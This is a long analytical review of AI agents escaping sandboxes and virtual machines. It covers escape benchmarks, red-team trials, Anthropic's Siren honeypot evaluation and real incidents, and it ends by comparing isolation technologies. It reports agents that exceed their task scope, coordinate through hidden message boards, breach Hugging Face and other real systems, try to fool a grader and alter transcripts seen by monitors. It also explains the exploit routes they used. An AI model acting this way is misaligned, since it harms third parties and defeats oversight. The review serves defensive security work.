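| Model | Failed runs | Failures in which the sandbox crashed | Success rate, if each model had 90 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 64% |

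Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. That holds only if someone investigates the crash. If the harness restarts broken sandboxes without alerting anyone, the agent can try again.

### What a score depends on

In the original tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many runs cost about a dollar. Marchand and colleagues warn that this trend is an average over very different flaws, and that agents that never succeed at one budget may still succeed at a larger one.

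Opus 4.5 succeeded about twice as often on the hard tasks when it was told what the weakness was, so finding the weakness was apparently a large part of the problem for that model. GPT-5 also benefited at first, but the advantage mostly disappeared once a run passed 100,000 tokens.

GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27 per cent of its runs, although it was newer than GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. It seems at least as likely that GPT-5.2 was refusing the task, since it stopped before using up its budget in 92 per cent of its failures, and about 46 per cent of its runs contained language that resembled a refusal. Opus 4.5 never stopped early. Scores on this benchmark therefore partly reflect whether a model will attempt the task, and a model that refuses can look less able than it is.

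The agents also found four ways out that the builders had not planned. Two relied on the virtual machine software's default login details, and two used a different kernel flaw from the intended one. The team closed these routes by replacing the defaults and removing unneeded features and permissions. Specialists had designed the sandboxes with escape in mind and still missed four ways out, so there is reason to doubt any operator who is confident of knowing all of a sandbox's weaknesses.

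The paper advises treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient. It cites guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that recommends using at least a virtual machine with a container inside it.

### GPT-5.6-Cyber against a virtual machine

In August 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a test of that stronger barrier, *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026). Dinaburg told an agent using GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model with strong hacking skills, to escape a virtual machine and read a file on the host. The virtual machine ran under QEMU and KVM on Dinaburg's own development computer, which used Debian 12, an older Linux release that still receives security updates. The agent escaped three times by Dinaburg's count, and Dinaburg updated the host after each of the first two escapes.

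The first attempt took about an hour. The agent identified Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), a flaw in the host's kernel that researchers had disclosed a few weeks earlier. No public attack code existed, so the agent wrote its own. The attack froze the host without giving the agent control, which SandboxEscapeBench would have scored as a failure. Dinaburg had "no doubt" that a revised version would have worked. Installing Debian's latest kernel blocked this attack.

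The second escape exploited libslirp, a library that gives virtual machines network access. Debian 12 still shipped a version with a known flaw, CVE-2026-9539. The agent combined this flaw with another, which libslirp's developers had fixed without requesting a CVE, and could then read and change the host's memory. Dinaburg had relied on Debian to pass on security fixes, but a distribution can easily miss a fix that has no CVE. A scan of the host for known CVEs would have found only the first flaw.

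Dinaburg then built the newest QEMU and libslirp from source, leaving out every feature the virtual machine did not need. The agent worked for about 12 hours, gave up on several approaches and then chained four flaws together. Three were zero-days. The fourth, according to SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test*, was a KVM flaw whose fix had not yet reached Debian's kernel. When Dinaburg published, QEMU's developers had received a report of one of the zero-days but had no fix for it.

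This was a trial on one machine, so it doesn't show how often agents escape. Dinaburg had also turned off the kernel's protections against processor flaws. The agent noticed and tried to use those flaws to read the host's memory, but found the method too unreliable, so turning off the protections probably didn't determine the outcome.

A bigger concern is that the agent started on the host and connected to the virtual machine from there. Dinaburg chose this setup because crashes would otherwise have repeatedly stopped the agent, and planned to check any final attack for cheating. But the setup may have helped the agent learn exactly which software the host was running. An agent confined to the virtual machine would have to work out more of this from inside. Dinaburg also rebooted the computer whenever the agent froze it, which an attacker cannot count on.

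The third escape is still hard to dismiss because the agent found new flaws in mature, widely used software and combined them into a working attack in about half a day. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Dinaburg's conclusion that an ordinary virtual machine has "too much attack surface", and that even running it with a display adds more.

Trail of Bits recommends specialised systems such as Firecracker, along with restricted access and fast patching. According to the summary of InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026), Firecracker "provided some containment" but vulnerabilities remained. The summary gives no number of attempts and names no flaw, so it is too vague to show how much better Firecracker did than QEMU. PwnEscape is firmer evidence that replacing QEMU with Firecracker leaves the host's kernel open to attack.

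### The Claude Cowork escape

A month before the Trail of Bits trial, SC Media UK ran the headline *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*. The article concerns Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that could run in a Linux virtual machine on a Mac. The security company Accomplish AI named the problem SharedRoot.

The virtual machine could access the Mac's files through a shared folder, and the design relied on restricting that folder to the virtual machine's administrator account. The flaw, CVE-2026-46331, let an ordinary user inside the virtual machine become its administrator. The agent could then reach whatever the person logged in to the Mac could, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. The CyberSec Guru's *Claude Cowork Sandbox Escape Lets AI Agent Break Out of Linux VM* points out that the attack did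 not break macOS or Apple's virtualisation software.

The term "zero-day" is also doubtful. Linux's developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June, so when Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot on 23 July, the danger was to virtual machines that had not received the fix. The agent escaped after the researchers connected a folder and sent it a short message, not on its own initiative.

Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users were exposed. Anthropic has since moved Cowork to the cloud by default, but people who still run it locally remain at risk. Updating the guest's kernel closes this route, and sharing only the folders a task needs would limit the damage from future ones.

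### Containers that held

Escape, a security company, got a more reassuring result. Its research scientist Arnaud Fanthomme describes the tests in *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), an article Escape sponsored on Help Net Security. The company does not seem to have published a separate technical report on the method.

Escape put agents in eleven containers and told them to read a file on the host. Nine containers had a configuration mistake. The other two had no known flaws. One was a hardened container under runc, the standard program for starting containers, and the other was the same container under gVisor. The agents were told that the exercise was authorised and where the file was, but not which container they were in. Four Claude models made 63 runs in total, with a budget of $2 per attempt.

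Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 escaped all of the first eight containers. Haiku escaped just the five easiest, but it succeeded on its first try, for less than 30 cents and in under four minutes. Only Opus 5.5 escaped the ninth container, and no agent escaped either hardened container.

The hardened containers were tested only a few times. Opus 5 attempted the first eight containers and the two hardened ones three times each. If the other three models attempted each container once, there were six attempts on each hardened container, or 12 in all. An agent that escapes with probability *p* would fail 12 independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)¹², which is above 5 per cent if *p* is below about 22 per cent. Twelve failures are therefore compatible with an agent that would escape one time in five.

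### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the targets. Escape's agents got out of most containers that had a mistake in them, as Marchand and colleagues would predict. The main contrast is that Escape's two hardened containers held while Dinaburg's virtual machine failed, even though a virtual machine sounds like the stronger barrier.

Time and effort probably account for most of that contrast. Opus 5's 30 runs took 81 minutes and cost $16.15, an average of 2.7 minutes and 54 cents each. Dinaburg's agent needed an hour for its first result and about 12 hours for its last, so it would also have failed if it had stopped after three minutes. When a container was too hard, the stronger models in Escape tried between seven and 22 things and stopped, so the $2 limit was not the main constraint. Dinaburg used a mode of OpenAI's Codex that keeps an agent working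 towards a goal, and the agent started many subagents.

The model may matter as well, because GPT-5.6-Cyber could be better at this work than the Claude models that Escape used. Nobody seems to have published a test with the same model in both set-ups, so the effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of the effort. The agent's position on the host may also have helped it.

The barriers also expose different code to the agent. Dinaburg's virtual machine came with QEMU's emulated devices and a networking library, which a container doesn't need. A hardened runc container still shares the host's kernel, and an agent given 12 hours could look for a flaw there. Fanthomme's article opens with an example of such a flaw (CVE-2026-74580), which Tencent found using an AI system built to hunt for kernel bugs. The flaw had been in Linux for about nine years. It lets an ordinary user become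 administrator and, in one set-up, lets a virtual machine write into the host's QEMU process.

Escape's tests are good evidence that correct configuration removes the quick, easy ways out, which even a small model can find, but weak evidence that a hardened container would survive a long attack. They do not show that containers are safer than virtual machines. A more useful test would give one strong model the same 12 hours against each of hardened runc, gVisor, Firecracker and QEMU, all on fully updated hosts.

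### A hardened company network

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has run a longer test on a simulated company network rather than a sandbox. The test is relevant to sandboxes because an agent that escapes one, or that has permission to use an internal network, can then try to reach other machines on the network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes the simulated network, called Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

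| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, which is 25 times Escape's spending limit for an attempt. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen before in its simulated networks.

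Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. How much the error helped is unclear. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error cannot explain the whole result, because that model failed every time.

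The lack of defenders in the Zero Energy test may matter more, because it left out evading detection, a skill that had barely improved, while testing network attack, which had. Irregular's September evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent on simulated network attacks but only 52 per cent on evading detection, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Two months later, the same model got through a hardened network in every completed run of AISI's test. The results may differ because the evaluators mean different things by "hardened". AISI's long runs, with a median of almost two days for this model, may also have contributed.

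AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either develop working zero-day attacks on many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is a single simulated network, so its results are mainly evidence about the second ability.

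### Tempting an agent to leave

In all these tests, someone had told the agent to break in or get out. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's Siren evaluation, which measures what an agent does without that instruction. The evaluation gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something outside the sandbox that would help the model finish, such as a file, a password or a simulated internet service.

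*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes Siren, Anthropic's honeypot system, which places agents in a weak sandbox surrounded by a hardened one. Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios and 26 types of weak sandbox, including Docker and gVisor containers and virtual machines. The tasks may mention urgency or ask the agent to search for something, but they never ask or permit it to leave the sandbox. The models run without the safeguards that Anthropic's products normally add.

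Anthropic counts separately how often a model reaches outside or tries to, how often it uses what it finds there, and how often that use is misaligned, meaning the model had no good reason to think the use was allowed. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, but that misaligned use occurred in only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. Misaligned use was 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5 and 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

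Cross's headline figure of 32 per cent is the broadest count and includes failed attempts. Misaligned use fell sharply between Mythos 5 and the newer models, and Anthropic is not sure why. Its researchers think training on tasks with explicit boundaries may have helped. The newer models may also have behaved better because they suspected they were being tested.

Models reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96 per cent less often when the system prompt described the sandbox, stated its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access. For the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2, the rate fell to about 2 per cent or lower. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tested a monitor that checks each action before it runs, and a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox. With the instructions, monitor and reporting tool combined, misaligned use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1 per cent for Mythos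 5.

### Ability without inclination

Models can become better able to escape a sandbox while becoming less inclined to try. Anthropic wrote in May that its models had become better aligned on most tests as they improved, but that more capable models are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. It had seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task, so a sandbox can fail even when the agent means no harm.

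Tests that went wrong also provide evidence about inclination. In one of the summer's breaches, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 AISI test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The evaluators had asked it to hack, but only inside a simulated network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and a related set of incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

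The measure an operator should care about depends on the attacker. If an agent has only its user's task to do, a low inclination to leave makes an escape less likely, even from a sandbox with an unknown vulnerability. But a malicious tenant gives the agent a reason to escape, and so does a third party whose planted text gets past the model's resistance. Against those attackers, an operator should plan for what the agent is able to do, and Dinaburg's trial is a better guide to that than Siren.

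Siren's percentages also apply only when an agent has a way out of the sandbox and a reason to use it. At a rate of 1.6 per cent, 1,000 sessions as tempting as Siren's would produce about 16 cases of misaligned use, but most real sessions are probably much less tempting. Anthropic cautions against reading the results as real-world rates, and says the added instructions and monitoring do not replace configuring the sandbox correctly and patching it.

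## Incidents in working systems

Incident reports show which controls fail in practice, but not how often, because companies rarely publish reports about attacks that a barrier stopped.

### Stolen computing time

Ray, an open-source system from the company Anyscale, divides AI work among a cluster of machines. Anyscale designed it for closed networks and did not require a login, so anyone who could connect to its job interface could run programs on the cluster. In March 2024 Oligo, the company that later found the ShadowMQ flaws, reported that criminals had been using exposed clusters for about seven months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. They mined cryptocurrency on the victims' machines and collected database passwords, cloud keys and access tokens. Anyscale disputed that the missing login was a vulnerability (CVE-2023-48022), and Oligo found that, because of the dispute, some security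 scanners did not report it.

In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, which used hijacked clusters to look for more victims. The attackers gave their mining programs the names of ordinary system processes and limited them to about 60 per cent of the processing power. The limit helps hide the mining on AI machines, where heavy load is normal and the owner's jobs still run, only more slowly. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, though not all of them were necessarily broken into. The main remedy is to put a firewall in front of Ray. Newer versions can also require a token, if the operator turns that on.

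An article by Tech Jack Solutions describes a 2026 campaign against Marimo, a notebook program for Python. The attackers exploited a flaw that let them run code remotely, and delivered their malware from a page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The malware, called "kagent", imitated the AI agent processes that run in Kubernetes clusters. Like the limit on mining, the disguise relied on activity the owner would expect.

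### How agents under test broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test of its own models. Each of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to turn a given vulnerability in a program into a working attack and retrieve a secret flag as proof. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent, both with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used the internal model, according to Greenblatt, who investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices with two researchers from the independent evaluator METR.

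The agents' containers had no direct internet connection. To install software, agents used Artifactory, a package store made by the company JFrog. OpenAI ran a copy inside its research network, and that copy could fetch files from outside. OpenAI's technical report and the disclosures that preceded it give this sequence, with times in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to Artifactory, the first known case |
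| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet |
| 26–27 June | Agents become administrators of Artifactory; a monitoring alert leads staff to the test, but they let it continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes Artifactory; OpenAI finds the compromise, rebuilds the server and resumes testing |
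| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up new message boards |
| 9 July | Agents take over a customer's container at Modal, a cloud company, and use it as a base |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 July | Hugging Face's servers give agents secret keys at 04:38 and run their commands at 16:07 |
| 12–13 July | Agents copy private data and source code; Hugging Face shuts them out |
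| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | Agents take over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure; OpenAI starts shutting down the test |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and discloses it |

Accounts differ on when the incident began, partly because they count different events as the start. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, a replay of the logged actions, starts at 02:28 on 9 July because it includes activity at the Modal base. That is six hours before OpenAI's first record of agents running code there, perhaps because the replay also includes preparatory steps. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, gives the start as "Thursday 8th", but 8 July was a Wednesday, and Hugging Face's log begins on Thursday 9 July.

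OpenAI gives more than one date for the earliest signs. The narrative in its report begins with a file that an agent wrote by accident on 8 May, but the list of events at the end has an agent writing a file on 20 April. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) starts from 7 May, based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August. 20 April is probably the best date for the first misuse of Artifactory, since OpenAI calls it the earliest confirmed. The break-in to Hugging Face's own servers began on 11 July. Agents had already used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials without permission in May, but OpenAI has no evidence connecting that activity to the July breach.

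### What the agents were trying to do

Some ExploitGym tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for another way to pass, and Artifactory was one of the few things they could reach. They could create folders in its cache, so they left messages for other agents in the folder names.

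OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts "thousands" of agents on the board, more than Greenblatt counted. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's report gives no total, but the company confirmed that number, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

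Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could have submitted correct ones. They held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts for cheating. They spent days trying to fool this grader, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have. Greenblatt concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked.

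OpenAI describes a simpler motive, that the agents were trying to find the solutions online. Greenblatt's explanation fits the evidence better, because many of the agents had already decided that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Its weakness is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Agents using that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

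The agents divided up the work. One with a large remaining budget sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some persuaded agents near the end of their budgets to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but give the group information. When an agent showed that Hugging Face's servers could leak files, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on the board joined in. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

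Some agents also broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that runs tool calls. They could then run one command while the transcript showed another. At least 96 transcripts contain such substitutions, all apparently small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's finding, unless the monitors use a different record from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. In either case, an operator cannot fully trust a log that depends on software the agent can replace.

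### The barriers that failed

| Component | Assumption that failed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Artifactory | Agents would use it only to install software | JFrog fixed the flaws; OpenAI removed it from the environment that runs agents' code |
| Separate sandboxes | Agents in different sandboxes could not communicate | OpenAI removed the service they shared |
| The kernel under Artifactory | Nobody could use a known flaw against it | OpenAI rebuilt the cluster |
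| Hugging Face's dataset service | A dataset could not make the server open its own files or run code | Hugging Face closed both routes |
| Hugging Face's clusters | An attacker who controlled one worker could not get much further | Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and tightened controls on new workloads |

In its early July repair, OpenAI removed the Artifactory password that many sandboxes shared and blocked the routes the agents had exploited. Less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents were using it to reach the internet again. They also found a way to replace a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with their own (CVE-2026-66384), but OpenAI found no sign that any machine ran the replacement. Willison notes that Artifactory 7.161.15, the release with the fixes, lists eight CVEs credited to OpenAI staff.

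At Hugging Face, the agents entered through the service that processes uploaded datasets. One kind of malicious dataset made the service return files from its own machine, including secret keys. Another contained a template that the service ran as code, a mistake similar to SGLang's chat-template flaw. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described both kinds as ways to run code, but according to OpenAI's later report, the first only leaked files. Starting with code running on one worker, the agents gained administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

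In the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, agents adapted a public exploit for CVE-2026-53362, the IPv6 flaw in the Linux kernel, to escape an Artifactory container and take control of the machine running it. A current kernel would have blocked this route, but other agents had already regained administrator access to Artifactory that day with a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left in its cache.

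Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent reconstruction from public evidence, reports that agents also sent data out through DNS requests, the same kind of channel Hadad found in Amazon's AgentCore. It adds that the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face.

### The credentials within reach

Some of the most useful credentials were already public. Besides the 14 credentials from Hugging Face users, agents found a password in an archive of pasted text. It gave them access to an account at another company, where they stored stolen data and attack files.

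Inside Hugging Face, the agents used each set of credentials to get others. They obtained database passwords, cloud keys, several kinds of token for the company's messaging platform and a private key for its code repositories. They also took a key to its virtual private network (VPN), which let them join the internal network and copy four private repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

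At OpenAI, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store on 19 July. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alarm that day. The credentials might have helped an attacker interfere with the tool.

### How the companies noticed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Around 26 May an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June the monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and saw that agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had administrator access, but the incident response leaders did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. The staff may have been slow to see the danger because scanning and break-ins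 look normal during a hacking test.

Hugging Face detected the breach with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The attack ran over a weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that 7,677 of the 17,613 logged actions took place on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover had been a problem.

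The company's investigators first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. Running the model locally also kept stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, at 12:03, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert that led to the discovery. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read the 956 secrets and escaped from the Artifactory container. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.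 The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of more of its agents. It says the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI judged the monitors against an incident it already understood, and staff did not stop the test when they received an alert in June. A new rule on how people respond may matter more. OpenAI expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

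### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. The earliest case dates from April. The models had to find a flag on another machine and were told that the scenario was fictional. But the test environment was connected to the internet, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. PBS reports that the models got in using basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords.

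Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate covers all the runs. An estimate of the chance that a model will attack a real system when it can should include only runs in which the model had internet access and might have mistaken a real system for its target.

The three models responded differently to signs that a target was real, according to CyberScoop. Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and continued. Mythos 5 noticed that it seemed to be on the open internet but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the system's date was in 2026. The newest, an unreleased model, stopped. The security company Sophos notes that a software package published during one of the tests reached 15 real systems, so the damage could have spread beyond the machine under attack.

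Anthropic later put Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. The two models took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but still at "concerning rates". Each time, the model had first stated that the environment was simulated. That was correct, but Mythos 5 had concluded the same about a real network, so a model's belief that it is in a test does little to protect the systems it can reach.

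Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found the April case only after OpenAI's announcement led it to look. The number of known incidents therefore depends heavily on who has searched their records. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens more cases of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst.

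### Misconfiguration and capability

Horatau (2026), a security engineer, calls the OpenAI case a "security operational failure rather than an AI capability result" in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. Horatau points out that every agent could reach a shared service with network access, and that OpenAI had not built the environment to hold hostile code. Researchers cited by Axios think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

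Misconfiguration was the main cause of Anthropic's three incidents. The environment had an internet connection it should not have had, and the models got into real systems with basic methods that a much weaker attacker could also have used.

Misconfigured test environments explain only part of what happened at OpenAI. The containers had no direct internet connection, and the agents got out through zero-days in Artifactory. In early July, OpenAI corrected the mistakes it knew about, but the agents found another route within two days. A weaker agent would probably not have escaped. The escape also depended on a package store that could reach the internet and on staff who let the test continue after an alert.

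The two explanations are compatible. An operator's configuration creates the openings, and a more capable agent can find and use more of them. An opening that older models never found can therefore become dangerous when a stronger model arrives, even if nobody has changed a setting. According to Willison, Hugging Face's engineers thought that a human attacker could have used the same exploits and that the main difference was speed. Ordinary mistakes are more dangerous when an agent can test thousands of paths in a weekend.

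Security also depends on how inclined a model is to attack. In OpenAI's preliminary tests after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products. But the harness and prompt, like the instructions Anthropic tested with Siren, do not remove any weakness that a model could exploit.

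Operators can control the configuration most directly, and part of OpenAI's worked. On 9 July, its network controls blocked an agent with full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox from connecting to the internet. The agent then sent its requests through Artifactory, which could still connect.

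## Measured costs and limits of isolation

As the OpenAI incident showed, kernel barriers and network controls stop different attacks, and most operators need both.

Red Hat tested this in July 2026 with three copies of a coding agent on OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes. The first copy ran in Kata Containers, an open-source system that gives each group of containers its own small virtual machine. The second ran in OpenShell, an Nvidia project that restricts an agent's files and sends its outgoing connections through a proxy but leaves it on the host's kernel. The third ran in OpenShell inside Kata. The testers tried two attacks on each copy:

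| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the agent's secrets to an outside server | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Copy Fail, the Linux kernel flaw | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

Copy Fail corrupts the page cache, the copies of file contents that a kernel keeps in memory. Containers built from the same image share those copies, so a change in one container shows up in the others. A Kata virtual machine has its own kernel and page cache, so the corruption stayed inside the virtual machine. But Kata forwards network traffic without checking its destination, so secrets still leaked over the network.

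Red Hat, which sells a product based on Kata, tried only one kernel flaw and one kind of leak. It labels the successful kernel attack "host compromised", but the evidence it describes is that another container on the machine read an altered file. Even so, the pattern would probably hold elsewhere, because it follows from how the two systems work.

Costs are harder to compare because the available figures come from different machines, workloads and years. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark.

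### Hardened containers

Anthropic's guide for operators includes a sample hardened Docker container. It removes all Linux capabilities (the separate powers that make up an administrator's rights) and stops programs from gaining new ones. The agent runs as an ordinary user, has no network access, and cannot change the container's system files. It gets at most 2 GB of memory, two processors and 100 processes.

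These settings add no second kernel and no boot, so they have almost no effect on speed or memory use, but they limit what the agent can do. The sample gives the agent a read-only copy of the user's code, which suits an agent that reviews code but not one that repairs it. It also forbids running programs stored in the temporary folders, which some software builds need to do. An operator who relaxes the settings until the agent can work may end up with a container much closer to the default.

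Hardening removes many of the configuration mistakes that let agents escape easily in the controlled tests, but it protects less well against a new flaw in the shared kernel.

Some operators use a weaker measure, a list of forbidden commands. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a study that tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. There are too many ways to write the same command for a list to cover them all.

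### gVisor

gVisor slows system calls but not computation. According to Anthropic's guide, pure computation has almost no overhead, simple system calls take about twice as long, and programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. The guide doesn't explain how anyone measured this, but the figures are close to those in *The True Cost of Containing* (2019), in which Young, Zhu and colleagues found simple calls 2.2 times slower and one test of opening and closing files 216 times slower. gVisor's developers have since reworked how it handles files, so the worst case today is probably milder.

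The effect on a whole job depends on how much of its time goes to the slow operations. If a share *f* of the original running time becomes *k* times slower, the job takes this many times as long:

total slowdown = (1 − *f*) + *f* × *k*

With *k* at 200, a job that spends 2 per cent of its time opening and closing files takes about five times as long. At 0.1 per cent, it takes about 20 per cent longer. Coding agents open and close files more than most programs do, because installing packages and building software involve thousands of small files. But they also spend much of their time waiting for the model, and gVisor doesn't affect that wait.

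Compatibility used to be another drawback of isolation. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, a demonstration on the gVisor project's site, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three different agents, a web browser and Docker inside gVisor with a few adjustments. Docker required extra network permissions, and a web-crawling tool needed fixed addresses because gVisor did not work with the tool's usual way of finding its own components.

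### Firecracker and Kata Containers

A virtual machine has to boot its own kernel and keep it in memory. Amazon's engineers designed Firecracker to keep startup time and memory overhead low. It starts a guest in under 125 milliseconds, and its monitor adds less than 5 MB of memory, not counting what the guest's kernel and programs use.

In their 2020 paper, Agache and colleagues measured memory overhead per virtual machine at about 3 MB for Firecracker and 131 MB for QEMU. Firecracker's weak point was storage, where it completed about 13,000 small disk operations a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. Amazon has worked on Firecracker's storage since then, but an operator whose agents handle large datasets should test it before adopting it.

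Kata fits virtual machines into systems built for containers. The operator changes one setting in Kubernetes and keeps the same container image. Kata can use several virtual machine monitors, including QEMU and Firecracker, so its start-up time and memory use depend on the monitor.

Kata normally shares files with the guest through virtiofs, which requires a file server on the host. An attacker in the guest can target that server, which Firecracker avoids by giving the guest raw block storage. The server still adds much less exposure than sharing the whole kernel would.

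| Barrier | What hostile code has to defeat | Start-up and memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened container | The host's kernel | Almost no cost | Almost no cost, but some programs fail |
| gVisor | The Sentry, then the host's kernel | No guest system to boot | Computation unaffected; system calls slower, file-heavy work much slower |
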